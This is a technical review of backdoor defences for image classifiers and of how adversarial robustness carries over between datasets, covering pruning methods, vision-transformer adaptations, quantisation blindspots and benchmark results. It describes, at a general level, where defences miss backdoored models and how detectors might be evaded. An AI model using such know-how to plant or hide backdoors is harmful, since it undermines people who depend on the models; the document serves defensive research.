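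The success of a repair also depends on which layer is pruned. After finding a trigger, Neural Cleanse can delete the neurons that respond to it. Wang and colleagues first did this in the second-to-last layer, which worked well for three of their four BadNets models. In the network for 1,283 faces, this layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them served both the backdoor and the normal task. Deleting enough neurons to reduce the ASR to 1.6% also lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Deleting neurons from the last convolutional layer instead brought the ASR below 1% in all four networks and reduced accuracy by less than one point. The researchers could compare layers because they had the real trigger. A defender would have only the reconstructed one, which is a good substitute only when it resembles the original.

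Wu and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by varying one important setting in each of several defences. They used CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, with BadNets and Blended attacks at 5% poisoning. For the pruning methods ANP, CLP and EP, the setting very strongly affected both attack success rate and clean accuracy. NAD trains the suspect model to imitate a fine-tuned copy. Too much emphasis on imitation badly reduced accuracy, while too little failed to remove the Blended backdoor.

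ABL and I-BAU changed little in the same test, but accuracy collapsed when Abad and colleagues ran both with their default settings on ImageNet-1K. A defence that is insensitive to a setting on one dataset can evidently still be sensitive to a change of dataset. Other settings, which Wu and colleagues held fixed, may also have mattered more.

Cheng and colleagues tested fine-pruning, NAD and ANP against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, varying two settings of each defence. Small changes in these settings led to large swings in all three defences' results. They had an interest in showing this because they were presenting a rival method, but Wu and colleagues' findings on NAD and ANP are consistent with it.

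Sometimes no setting of a defence works. When Cheng and colleagues used the pruning method RNP against an attack that adds a reflection to each image, deleting more neurons lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy together. They conclude that some neurons contributed to both the backdoor and normal classification. Even a defender who could measure the ASR would have had to choose between keeping the backdoor and damaging the model.

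The same setting can also have different effects in different networks. The pruning method AWN multiplies each filter by a number between 0 and 1, and pushes some of these numbers towards zero by adding a penalty equal to their sum times a constant. With a constant of 0.001, the penalty starts at 1 in a network with 1,000 filters and at 5 in a network with 5,000. The classification error doesn't grow in the same way, so the same constant leads to much heavier pruning in the larger network. Dunnett and colleagues find the same flaw in MM-BD, which limits neurons' outputs much as UNIT does. Dividing the penalty by the number of filters would be an easy correction, but nobody seems to have tested how much of the variation between architectures it would remove.

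Neural Cleanse has a similar problem with its mask, which has 1,024 values for a 32 × 32 image and 50,176 for a 224 × 224 image. It largely avoids the problem by adjusting λ until the trigger works on enough images. UNIT also adjusts its own penalty, and the defender only has to set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, which a defender can measure.

This choice seems to have a fairly small effect on the ASR. In a test on CIFAR-10 with one attack, Cheng and colleagues varied the permitted accuracy loss from 0.01% to 10%, and the ASR after the defence ranged only from 4.0% to 1.1%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points at the strictest limit and 10.5 points at the loosest, slightly more than the limit in both cases. UNIT still has internal settings, such as the number of steps, but four combinations of these gave ASRs between 3.8% and 5.5%. Designs like this address the tuning problem most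 directly, but a defence that is easy to tune can still rely on a pattern that some attacks lack.

### Fewer clean images per class

Papers often state the clean data a repair method uses as a share of the training set, commonly 5%. On CIFAR-10, that is 250 images per class. The table shows how many images per class the same share, or the same total number of images, provides on other datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class, with 5% of the training set | Images per class, with 2,500 in total |
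|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | 250 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 25 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | about 64 | 2.5 |

NAD, for example, first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model. For each clean image, it then condenses the outputs of a layer in the copy into an *attention map*, which shows where in the image the network responds most strongly. Finally, it trains the original model to classify the clean images correctly and to produce attention maps that match the copy's.

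Both rounds of training use the same few images. If the copy overfits, it memorises those images and gets worse at new ones, and the original learns to imitate a worse network. The copy may also still contain the backdoor, because a network can fit clean images perfectly while still responding to the trigger.

When Dunnett and colleagues reduced the number of clean images, NAD, FT-SAM and PBE lost much more clean accuracy and became much worse at restoring the correct labels of images with triggers. SAU was affected less. BNP, which only prunes, stayed stable on both measures. Dunnett and colleagues point out that FT-SAM does not limit how far the weights can drift over many steps.

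A shortage of clean images therefore harms fine-tuning, but it can't fully explain why defences get worse on larger datasets. Most methods did worse on Tiny ImageNet even with as many images *per class* as on CIFAR-10, so something else about the harder dataset must matter. Studies that fix the total number of images instead couldn't separate the two effects.

UNIT caps neuron activations without changing the network's weights, so it should be less prone to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with progressively smaller amounts of clean data.

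| Clean data | Images per class | Clean accuracy, average of 14 attacks | ASR, average of 14 attacks | ASR, Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 94.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 500 | 91.9% | 3.0% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 250 | 91.8% | 3.2% | 15.0% |
| 1% | 50 | 89.4% | 5.9% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 87.6% | 8.4% | 58.6% |

The defence still works well on average with only five images per class. The exception is Adap-Blend, whose ASR after the defence more than triples when the data is cut from 5% to 1%. This is probably because its poisoned images produce outputs close to those of clean images, so a ceiling that is slightly off lets them through. A shortage of data and a weak pattern can therefore make each other worse, and an average over mostly easier attacks would hide this.

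### Choosing the best result on the benchmark

Research teams presumably try many versions of a defence before publishing one, changing the loss, the threshold or the layer each time. If they choose the version that does best on their benchmark, its score will tend to be too good, even if they are careful and honest.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a defence, each with a true ASR of 20%, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 measured ASRs would be 1.87 standard deviations, or 9.3 points, below the true value. If the team published that version, it would report an ASR of about 11%, and anyone who repeated the experiment would get about 20%.

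The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of versions, from 5.8 points for 5 versions to 12.5 points for 100. It is smaller if chance affects the versions' scores in much the same way, for instance because the team tests them all on the same backdoored model.

In practice, some versions really are better than others, so selection does some good. If the true ASRs also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-scoring of 20 versions will on average look 13.2 points better than a typical version, and half of that advantage will be due to luck.

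"Luck" here can mean two things. One is the random variation between runs that Abad and colleagues found. Averaging repeated runs reduces this. The other, which produces a generalisation gap, is a version's fit to the benchmark. A version may truly be 5 points better on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but no better on average across other datasets and networks. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of luck, but repeating runs on CIFAR-10 will not reveal the second.

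The arithmetic of selection is certain, but we can only guess how much it matters for backdoor defences, because researchers don't normally report how many versions they tried. Dunnett and colleagues found that progress since 2018 was less substantial than most papers claim. Selection would produce this result, but it could also arise if researchers tuned their own methods more carefully than the older ones they compared them with, or if the new methods' default settings didn't suit the new tests. Researchers could check for selection directly by choosing the best version on one group of backdoored models and reporting its results on another.

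Testing on more settings reduces the exaggeration. If the team judged each of its 20 versions by the average over 16 independent settings, the standard deviation would fall from 5 points to 1.25, and the winner would look only 2.3 points better than it is. But settings that share a dataset or network are not independent, so testing 16 attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 would help much less.

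## Why do defences built for convolutional networks work less well on transformers?

Many backdoor defences delete or adjust particular parts of a convolutional network. Vision transformers lack some of those parts, so anyone applying such a defence to a transformer must first choose what it should act on instead. That choice explains some of the poor results. But people usually also train vision transformers differently from convolutional networks, so it is hard to tell how much the architecture itself matters.

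### Parts with no counterpart

When Liu and colleagues prune a "neuron" in a convolutional layer, they remove a whole channel, the output of one filter. Many convolutional networks also apply *batch normalisation*, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images. The network stores running averages of both for use after training.

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a *token*, and adds a class token that gathers information for the final answer. In each block, attention moves information between tokens, then a small fully connected network processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token instead of replacing it. *Layer normalisation* rescales each token using only that token's mean and variance, so it stores no averages from training.

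BNP, one of the pruning methods that Dunnett and colleagues tested, relies on a stored mean and variance for each channel, which a standard vision transformer does not have. BNP compares these stored values with the ones it measures on clean images. The stored values come from a training set that included poisoned images, so a channel that reacts to the trigger should show a large difference.

CLP's calculation still works on a transformer, but it measures something different. For each neuron, CLP finds the largest singular value of a matrix of weights. In a convolutional layer, this matrix has a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter. In a transformer's fully connected layers, a neuron has one weight per input, so its matrix has a single row and the largest singular value is the Euclidean norm of that row.

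Fine-pruning is easier to adapt because a defender can prune neurons outside convolutional layers. *PASTA* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on vision transformers, nevertheless calls fine-pruning inapplicable to them because they have no convolutional layers. Pleiter and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, pruned the fully connected layers of a transformer that classifies rows of a table. The attack success rate (ASR) began to fall only after they had removed about 20% of those layers' output neurons, when clean accuracy was already dropping, and they had to remove half to eliminate the backdoor. Pruning the attention layers as well doubled the loss of accuracy. Fine-pruning could be applied to this transformer, but the model lacked the idle backdoor neurons that the method is designed to remove.

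*PASTA* reports a similar result for ANP, a defence designed for convolutional networks. Applied to a vision transformer's fully connected layers, ANP lowered clean accuracy along with the ASR. Researchers presenting an attack benefit when defences fail, but this result matches what Pleiter and colleagues found.

RNP first trains the network to get clean images wrong, then learns which filters to mask so that it can do its normal task again. In *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, Li (2024) could not reproduce RNP on vision transformers, despite following an earlier study's advice to mask the outputs of linear layers instead of normalisation layers. One failed attempt can't show whether the method, its settings or the code was at fault.

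*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) instead masks individual positions in the list of numbers that represents each token, and suggests masking the matrices inside the attention step as an alternative. Researchers have not agreed on which part of a transformer is equivalent to a channel in a convolutional network.

### A backdoor as a direction

There may be no such equivalent, because a transformer can represent a feature as a *direction*, a particular combination of many numbers in a token, so no single number corresponds to the feature. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backdoors take this form, using public ViT-B/16 models that other researchers had backdoored with seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

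For each model, they ran pairs of images through the network, one clean and one with the trigger, and calculated

r = average of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)

at each layer. To check that r controls the backdoor, they added it to the tokens of clean images, and on average 93.7% of the images switched to the target class. Subtracting it from images with the trigger restored the correct answer for 53.8%.

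They then removed the direction from the model's weights. If r̂ is the direction from the most representative layer, scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that writes to the tokens becomes

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W.

The layer's output then has no component along r̂. For example, if each token is represented by only two numbers, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer outputs (5, 0), then the part of the output along r̂ is 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4). Pruning works badly here because deleting the first number removes the whole output, and deleting the second changes nothing.

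The table shows the results for the 33 models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

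The ASR fell below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. The backdoor and the normal task were therefore largely separable in these transformers, which suggests that pruning damages accuracy because it removes the wrong units. This explanation is an inference, because Karayalçin and colleagues did not prune the same models.

Their procedure requires the trigger, so it is not a defence, but it shows some regularities that a defence could use. The same attack produced a similar pattern across layers on different datasets and at different poisoning rates. Subtle triggers such as WaNet's reached the class token in earlier layers than fixed patterns did. A smaller test with BadNets and WaNet gave similar results on two other transformer designs, DeiT and Swin.

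Karayalçin and colleagues also built a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It checks whether weights in the early layers align with the direction that the final layer uses to score a class, as they might if the backdoor were a shortcut to that class. The detector takes about a minute per model. It detected WaNet and BPP easily, gave often borderline results on SSBA, and missed patch triggers entirely. An attacker who controls training could probably evade it.

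### How much is due to the architecture?

People usually train convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch, but fine-tune vision transformers that were pretrained on a large image collection. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* compares two ResNet-18 networks, one pretrained and one trained from scratch. Poisoned images are separate from clean ones in the pretrained network but mixed with them in the other. When a defence does worse on a transformer, the cause could therefore be pretraining rather than the architecture.

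The dataset also has a large effect. Li ran I-BAU and ABL, both from the era of convolutional networks, against 11 attacks on the same type of pretrained vision transformer. The table shows how many attacks still succeeded more than half the time against each defence, including Li's own, Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning (IEU).

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 3 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
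| ABL | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| IEU | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

I-BAU stopped most attacks on traffic signs but failed against most on Tiny ImageNet, even though the architecture was the same. Li had tuned ABL on each dataset against BadNets attacks that used a white square as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, ABL cut the attack success rate to 9.7% for that trigger, but left it at 100% for a grid pattern in the same corner.

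Karayalçin and colleagues found another case in which the dataset may matter more than the architecture. In backdoored convolutional networks, adversarial perturbations tend to push images towards the attacker's target class, and some defences rely on this. The tendency was weak for most attacks in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the results were closer to those for convolutional networks, so the cause may be the number of classes.

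### Defences designed for transformers

Early transformer defences used patches and attention. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) randomly delete or shuffle patches of each incoming image and count how often the prediction changes. Deleting patches tends to disrupt a small trigger while the transformer still recognises the object. When the trigger is spread over the whole image, shuffling patches tends to make the object unrecognisable while the trigger keeps working.

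Any image classifier can run this test, but the contrast is weaker in convolutional networks. Against a reflection trigger on Tiny ImageNet, the test caught 90.9% of poisoned images with a vision transformer and 12.0% with ResNet-18. Doan and colleagues pretrained all the networks, so this is better evidence of a real difference between architectures than most comparisons. They state that the test wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on transformers, but in their own results for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet the rate is about 35%.

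*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) tests a defence that places a black square over the image patch with the most influence on the prediction. This cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 16.4% on ViT-Base but slightly raised it on ResNet-50, from 34.8% to 37.2%. The paper uses different tools to locate the patch in the two kinds of network, which may account for part of the gap. Like Neural Cleanse, the defence assumes that the trigger is small. It also assumes that the defender roughly knows the trigger's size.

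Later methods depend less on the internal parts of a transformer. IEU first trains a one-layer transformer on the suspect data, which is meant to learn the trigger but little else. When this small network is very confident about an image, the main network unlearns that image instead of learning it. On CIFAR-10, IEU kept the ASR of four attacks below 5% on five transformer designs, below 8% on ResNet-18 and below 12% on VGG-11. It failed most clearly on GTSRB, where the ISSBA attack still succeeded every time because clean traffic signs were almost as easy for the small network to learn as poisoned ones.

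The decoy-shortcut defence from 2026 uses a similar idea. It trains a simple branch alongside the main network, encourages the branch to absorb the backdoor, and then discards it. In a convolutional network, the branch is a short stack of convolutions with batch normalisation, one for each point where the main network halves the image's resolution. A standard vision transformer has no such points, so the defence instead uses a branch of transformer blocks, with half as many blocks as the main network.

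With that change, the defence cut the ASR of BadNets on ImageNet-1K from about 98% to below 1% on three sizes of vision transformer, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. These are the developers' own results for one attack on pretrained models. Branches with a quarter or three quarters of the blocks also worked well. Because a branch three quarters as deep as the network is not much simpler than the network itself, the training penalties that push the two branches apart may matter more than the difference in depth.

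### Changing the precision instead of the architecture

A defence can fail even when the architecture stays the same. *Quantisation* makes a model smaller and faster by storing its weights with fewer bits, so an 8-bit weight can take only 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, trained ResNet-18 models with BadNets backdoors on two datasets and tested whether five defences could detect the backdoors. Four missed them even before quantisation, at the full 32 bits. The table gives the results for the fifth, Neural Cleanse.

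| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | detected |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | missed |
| GTSRB | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | detected |
| GTSRB | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | missed |
| GTSRB | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | detected |

The difference between the datasets at 4 bits probably matters little in practice. Rounding lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 38 points, so nobody would use it.

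The 8-bit failures are more surprising because the models worked as well as they did at full precision. At full precision on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found a trigger of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, it found a trigger of size 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye think rounding created flat regions where the search got stuck.

A simpler explanation is that Neural Cleanse's search received no gradient from the classification error, because the PyTorch function used for the 8-bit models produces layers that don't support gradients. Only the size penalty would then guide the search, and it would shrink every trigger equally. The 4-bit models had coarser weights but ran ordinary calculations that support gradients, and Neural Cleanse succeeded on one of them.

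A defender should check a model for backdoors both before and after quantising it. Checking beforehand, as Pandey and Ye recommend, would avoid the problem here, but it can miss the attack described in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), in which the backdoor stays dormant until someone quantises the model. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in the full-precision versions. In the quantised versions, it detected the backdoor for four combinations of dataset and network and missed it for the others.

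### One defence for all networks, or one per family?

The best argument for a defence that works on any architecture is that attackers can move their attacks to a new architecture with little redesign, so defenders who need a new version for each one will always be some way behind. Doan and colleagues ran BadNets and WaNet on two types of vision transformer, and both attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on all three datasets. *TrojViT* reports that attacks designed for convolutional networks do poorly when naively moved to transformers, but its purpose is to present an attack made for transformers.

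Even so, building one version of a defence for each architecture family seems a reasonable aim. Defenders normally know their architecture and can pick the matching version. They don't know the trigger, so depending on a particular type of attack is a much more serious weakness. The decoy-shortcut defence suggests that replacing one component may be enough when a defence is based on how networks learn, but methods that look for a suspicious channel need a new idea of where the backdoor is.

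A defence with a separate version for each architecture family would still need testing within each family. CLP damaged EfficientNet much more than other convolutional networks, and the similar results for ViT, DeiT and Swin come from only two attacks on one dataset. Each version also needs its own tests across attacks and datasets, because results for the convolutional version are weak evidence of how well the transformer version works.

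## Does robustness to adversarial examples carry over between datasets?

Adversarial training, the main defence against adversarial examples, can be applied to almost any labelled dataset, but it protects models much better on some datasets than on others. An adversarially trained model also loses much of its robustness when tested on images from another dataset, even one with the same classes.

### How adversarial training works

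Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training instead reduces the error on the worst permitted version of each image. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write this goal as

min_θ E[ max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} loss(θ, x′) ],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over images. The condition under "max" means that no pixel value in the altered image x′ may differ from the original x by more than ε.

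The "max" is an attack and the "min" is training against it. For each image, the attack changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error, limits the total change to each value to ε, and repeats this several times. One ordinary training step then updates the network using the altered image and its correct label. With ten attack steps per image, training needs roughly 11 times the usual computation.

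The procedure needs only labelled images, a network with usable gradients and a value for ε. It doesn't depend on finding a suspicious neuron and, unlike Neural Cleanse, doesn't need a separate search for each class. It is therefore easy to rerun on a new dataset, but the results differ between datasets. Schmidt and colleagues got a robust accuracy of around 90% on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10, which was then the best published figure. The CIFAR-10 network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly and resisted attacks on nearly all its training images, but much of that robustness didn't extend to new images from the same dataset.

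### Why robustness can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a shortage of data can cause this problem whatever the training method. In their simplest case, each example consists of d numbers, drawn from a Gaussian centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The numbers in μ have a typical size of 1, and the Gaussian's standard deviation is proportional to d^(1/4).

A simple learner multiplies each of its n training examples by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results to get its weights, w. It then classifies a new example x by the sign of w · x. With one training example, it misclassifies at most 1% of ordinary test examples. If an attacker can change every number in a test example by ε, the learner needs about ε²√d training examples to do as well, up to a constant factor and except when ε is very small. Other methods can't do much better, since with fewer than about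 ε²√d / log d training examples, any learning algorithm misclassifies nearly 50% of test examples under attack, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

The reason is similar to the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. The weights equal μ plus leftover noise of size about d^(1/4)/√n. On an ordinary example, the noise's effects have random signs and mostly cancel. An attacker matches each change to the sign of the weight, so the effects add up and move the output by about ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n. The correct answer has a margin of about d, so the attack stops working once n is well above ε²√d.

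Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 colour images raises √d from 55 to 388, so this formula requires seven times as many examples. Halving ε, as *RobustBench* does for ImageNet, divides the required number by four. Real images are not Gaussian, so these ratios are only illustrative.

A second case in the same paper shows that the structure of the data matters as well as its size. Here every input value is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to −1 or +1 before classification removes small changes, so the extra examples are no longer needed. MNIST is close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step to an ordinary network gave almost the best robustness then known on MNIST for changes of up to 0.1. Photographs have many intermediate shades, so rounding them this way would destroy information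 the network needs. A defence can therefore do very well on MNIST for a reason that doesn't apply to other datasets.

Results from real networks support the idea that data is a bottleneck. Croce and colleagues' *RobustBench* tables list one 2020 method with and without extra training images, using the same WideResNet-70-16 network. The extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0% to 36.9% on CIFAR-100. The theorem doesn't directly explain the difference in robust accuracy between the two datasets, which have the same image size and number of images. But CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and its classes are harder to tell apart.

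### RobustBench and AutoAttack

*RobustBench* ranks defended models using AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. The first two follow the gradient and adjust their step sizes automatically, but they use different measures of error. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square, needs only the model's outputs.

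Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). They ran it on 49 models from recent defence papers, with the same settings for every dataset and network. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack therefore generalises well as a procedure, unlike most backdoor defences with their default settings.

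Croce and colleagues exclude from the RobustBench leaderboards models with zero gradients, models that make random choices and models that run an optimisation for each input. Standard attacks often fail on such models even when the models are not robust. The leaderboards therefore mainly cover adversarial training and give little information about defences that add random noise to an image. The RobustBench maintainers also invite results from adaptive attacks, because AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness.

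### Do the same methods lead on every dataset?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on these leaderboards with ordinary ones. The table combines Bunzel's counts and averages with the best results in Croce and colleagues' model tables, which cover slightly fewer models. The last row includes only models for which Bunzel found the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

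| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted change to each pixel value | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Number of models | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.4% | 32.1% | 46.7% |
| Best robust accuracy | 73.7% | 42.7% | 59.7% |
| Clean accuracy of the best model | 93.7% | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Average clean accuracy lost to the defence | 7.9 points | 14.0 points | 8.5 points |

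When attackers can change images by the same amount, the best CIFAR-100 model's accuracy under attack is 31 percentage points lower than the best CIFAR-10 model's. Some of this gap arises because CIFAR-100 is harder even without an attack, but the difference in clean accuracy is only 18 points. The best CIFAR-10 model keeps 79% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 57% for the best CIFAR-100 model. The best ImageNet model keeps 76%, but against changes half as large. There are more models for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet combined, though none of the CIFAR-10 models dates from after 2024.

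The ImageNet figure also understates how much robustness is possible. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) presents AdvXL, which trains very large transformers on web-scale data. AdvXL beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, which implies a robust accuracy of about 71%, but the model tables don't include it.

Only four papers have models in all three tables. Two of them rank near the top in each. MeanSparse is second, second and third on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and MixedNUTS is sixth, third and fourth. Both build on adversarially trained networks, so their high ranks are partly due to those networks. The other two papers have less consistent results. For example, the largest model in one of them, the transformer XCiT-L12, ranks 43rd, 9th and 19th.

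The best architectures also differ between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the highest-ranked transformer is XCiT-L12, and most of the models above it are WideResNets. On ImageNet, the top 16 models are all transformers or ConvNeXts, a more recent kind of convolutional network, and the first WideResNet variant is 17th. Ranks are only a rough guide, because research teams choose which leaderboards to enter and use networks of very different sizes. Still, they suggest that general approaches, such as using more data and larger networks, carry over better than a particular architecture.

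The highest achievable robust accuracy on each dataset is also unclear. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which presents the top CIFAR-10 model, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that adversarial training will level off at about 90% on CIFAR-10. From a small test with people, they estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some altered images no longer clearly show the original class. If so, the best model's 73.7% is about 16 points below the maximum, rather than 26. The same ε might make more images ambiguous on one dataset than on another, so tests that use the same ε may not be equally hard.

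### The same classes in different pictures

The leaderboards show how well adversarial training works when researchers rerun it on a new dataset. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead tests already trained models on different images or against different attacks. It reports about 60,700 evaluations of 706 robust models. Of these models, 187 came from *RobustBench* or other published work, and the researchers trained the rest.

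The tests on changed images used four alternative datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, with the same classes but different sources or styles. They also used images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The attacks on these images were the kind the models had trained against.

The tests with changed attacks used the original test images and six attacks that the models had not been trained against. Two changed only the size of the perturbation or how that size was measured. The other four shifted colours, bent the image slightly, or limited the change using a neural network's measure of visual difference.

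The table shows the average fall in robust accuracy. It also gives a ceiling, which Li and colleagues calculated by extending the observed trend to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy in the original setting.

| Models | Fall on changed images | Ceiling | Fall under unseen attacks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel value | 18 points | 66% | 18 points | 52% |
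| CIFAR-10, limit on the sum of squared changes | 20 points | 71% | 42 points | 35% |
| ImageNet, limit on each pixel value | 27 points | 43% | 22 points | 52% |

Changed images are also harder to classify without an attack, but this explains only part of the fall in robust accuracy. For the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% on changed images, a relative loss of about 18%. Robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, a relative loss of about 37%.

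Averaged over both kinds of change, the top and bottom models in Li and colleagues' main comparison lost almost the same share of their original robust accuracy, 43% and 42%. The top model lost more percentage points (30.6 against 18.3) but was still 15 points ahead. Li and colleagues conclude that the most robust models lose the most, so progress on the original test brings diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points, but not in proportion to the models' original robust accuracy.

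For most kinds of changed image, robust accuracy on the original test images predicted robust accuracy on the changed ones, with a straight line accounting for over 90% of the variation between models (R² above 0.9). According to the OODRobustBench website, Croce and colleagues had earlier found a similar relationship, but for only three kinds of change and 39 models. No later study seems to have repeated the larger test.

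The prediction was less accurate for fog, contrast, noise and some of the alternative image collections. On ImageNet, 10 extra points of robust accuracy on ordinary images went with only about one extra point on foggy ones. Even without an attacker, fog can harm adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of 1,000 very foggy images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Averaged over all kinds of image damage, however, adversarial training helps.

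Some models were also exceptions. The training method HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9, and one model trained with HAT fell from 22nd place to 57th in the overall ranking. A model that used hypersphere embedding rose from 70th to third because it did so well against unseen attacks. Li and colleagues ran those attacks with fixed settings, so an attack designed for the model might remove some of its advantage.

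Robustness to one limit on pixel changes predicted robustness to other such limits fairly well, with R² above 0.7, but barely predicted robustness to some other attacks. On CIFAR-10, there was no correlation between robustness to pixel changes of 8/255 and robustness to attacks that bend the image. A leaderboard score therefore predicts a model's robustness on new pictures of the same things much better than its robustness to a new kind of attack.

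The estimated upper limits are less certain than the measured drops, because they are extrapolated from a trend well beyond any existing model. A new training method could also break the trend. Li and colleagues found several methods that did better than the trend predicts, and of the architectures they compared, vision transformers beat the prediction by the widest margin.

None of these tests involved new classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier can only output one of its ten classes, so testing it on traffic signs would require retraining at least part of it, whereas a purifier can process images of new classes without retraining.

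### Purifiers trained on another dataset

A purifier tries to remove adversarial perturbations from an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, a well-known example, adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Like any denoiser, the diffusion model may distort images unlike those it was trained on.

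Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, tested DiffPure and two other purifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training each purifier on one dataset or the other. They used AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255. The attack targeted only the classifier, as if the attacker didn't know about the purifier, so it was not adaptive. Without a purifier, robust accuracy was zero on both datasets.

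| Test images | Purifier | Clean, same training dataset | Robust, same training dataset | Clean, other training dataset | Robust, other training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 89.6% | 89.5% | 94.5% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DISCO | 89.3% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAEP | 92.3% | 88.7% | 91.6% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 62.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DISCO | 69.8% | 76.9% | 72.5% | 69.2% |
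| CIFAR-100 | MAEP | 73.7% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 68.8% |

Chen and Lu say in their text that DiffPure's robust accuracy falls from 89.45% to 69.0% when it moves from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. This seems to be a slip, because according to their caption the 69.0% comes from a purifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy of 94.5% confirms the caption, since the CIFAR-100 classifier reaches only 81.7% even without a purifier.

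DiffPure lost about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100 when it used the wrong purifier. Each loss is measured on a single classification task, so a harder task can't explain it. With the right purifier each time, its results on the two datasets differ by 28 points, but that gap includes the difference in difficulty.

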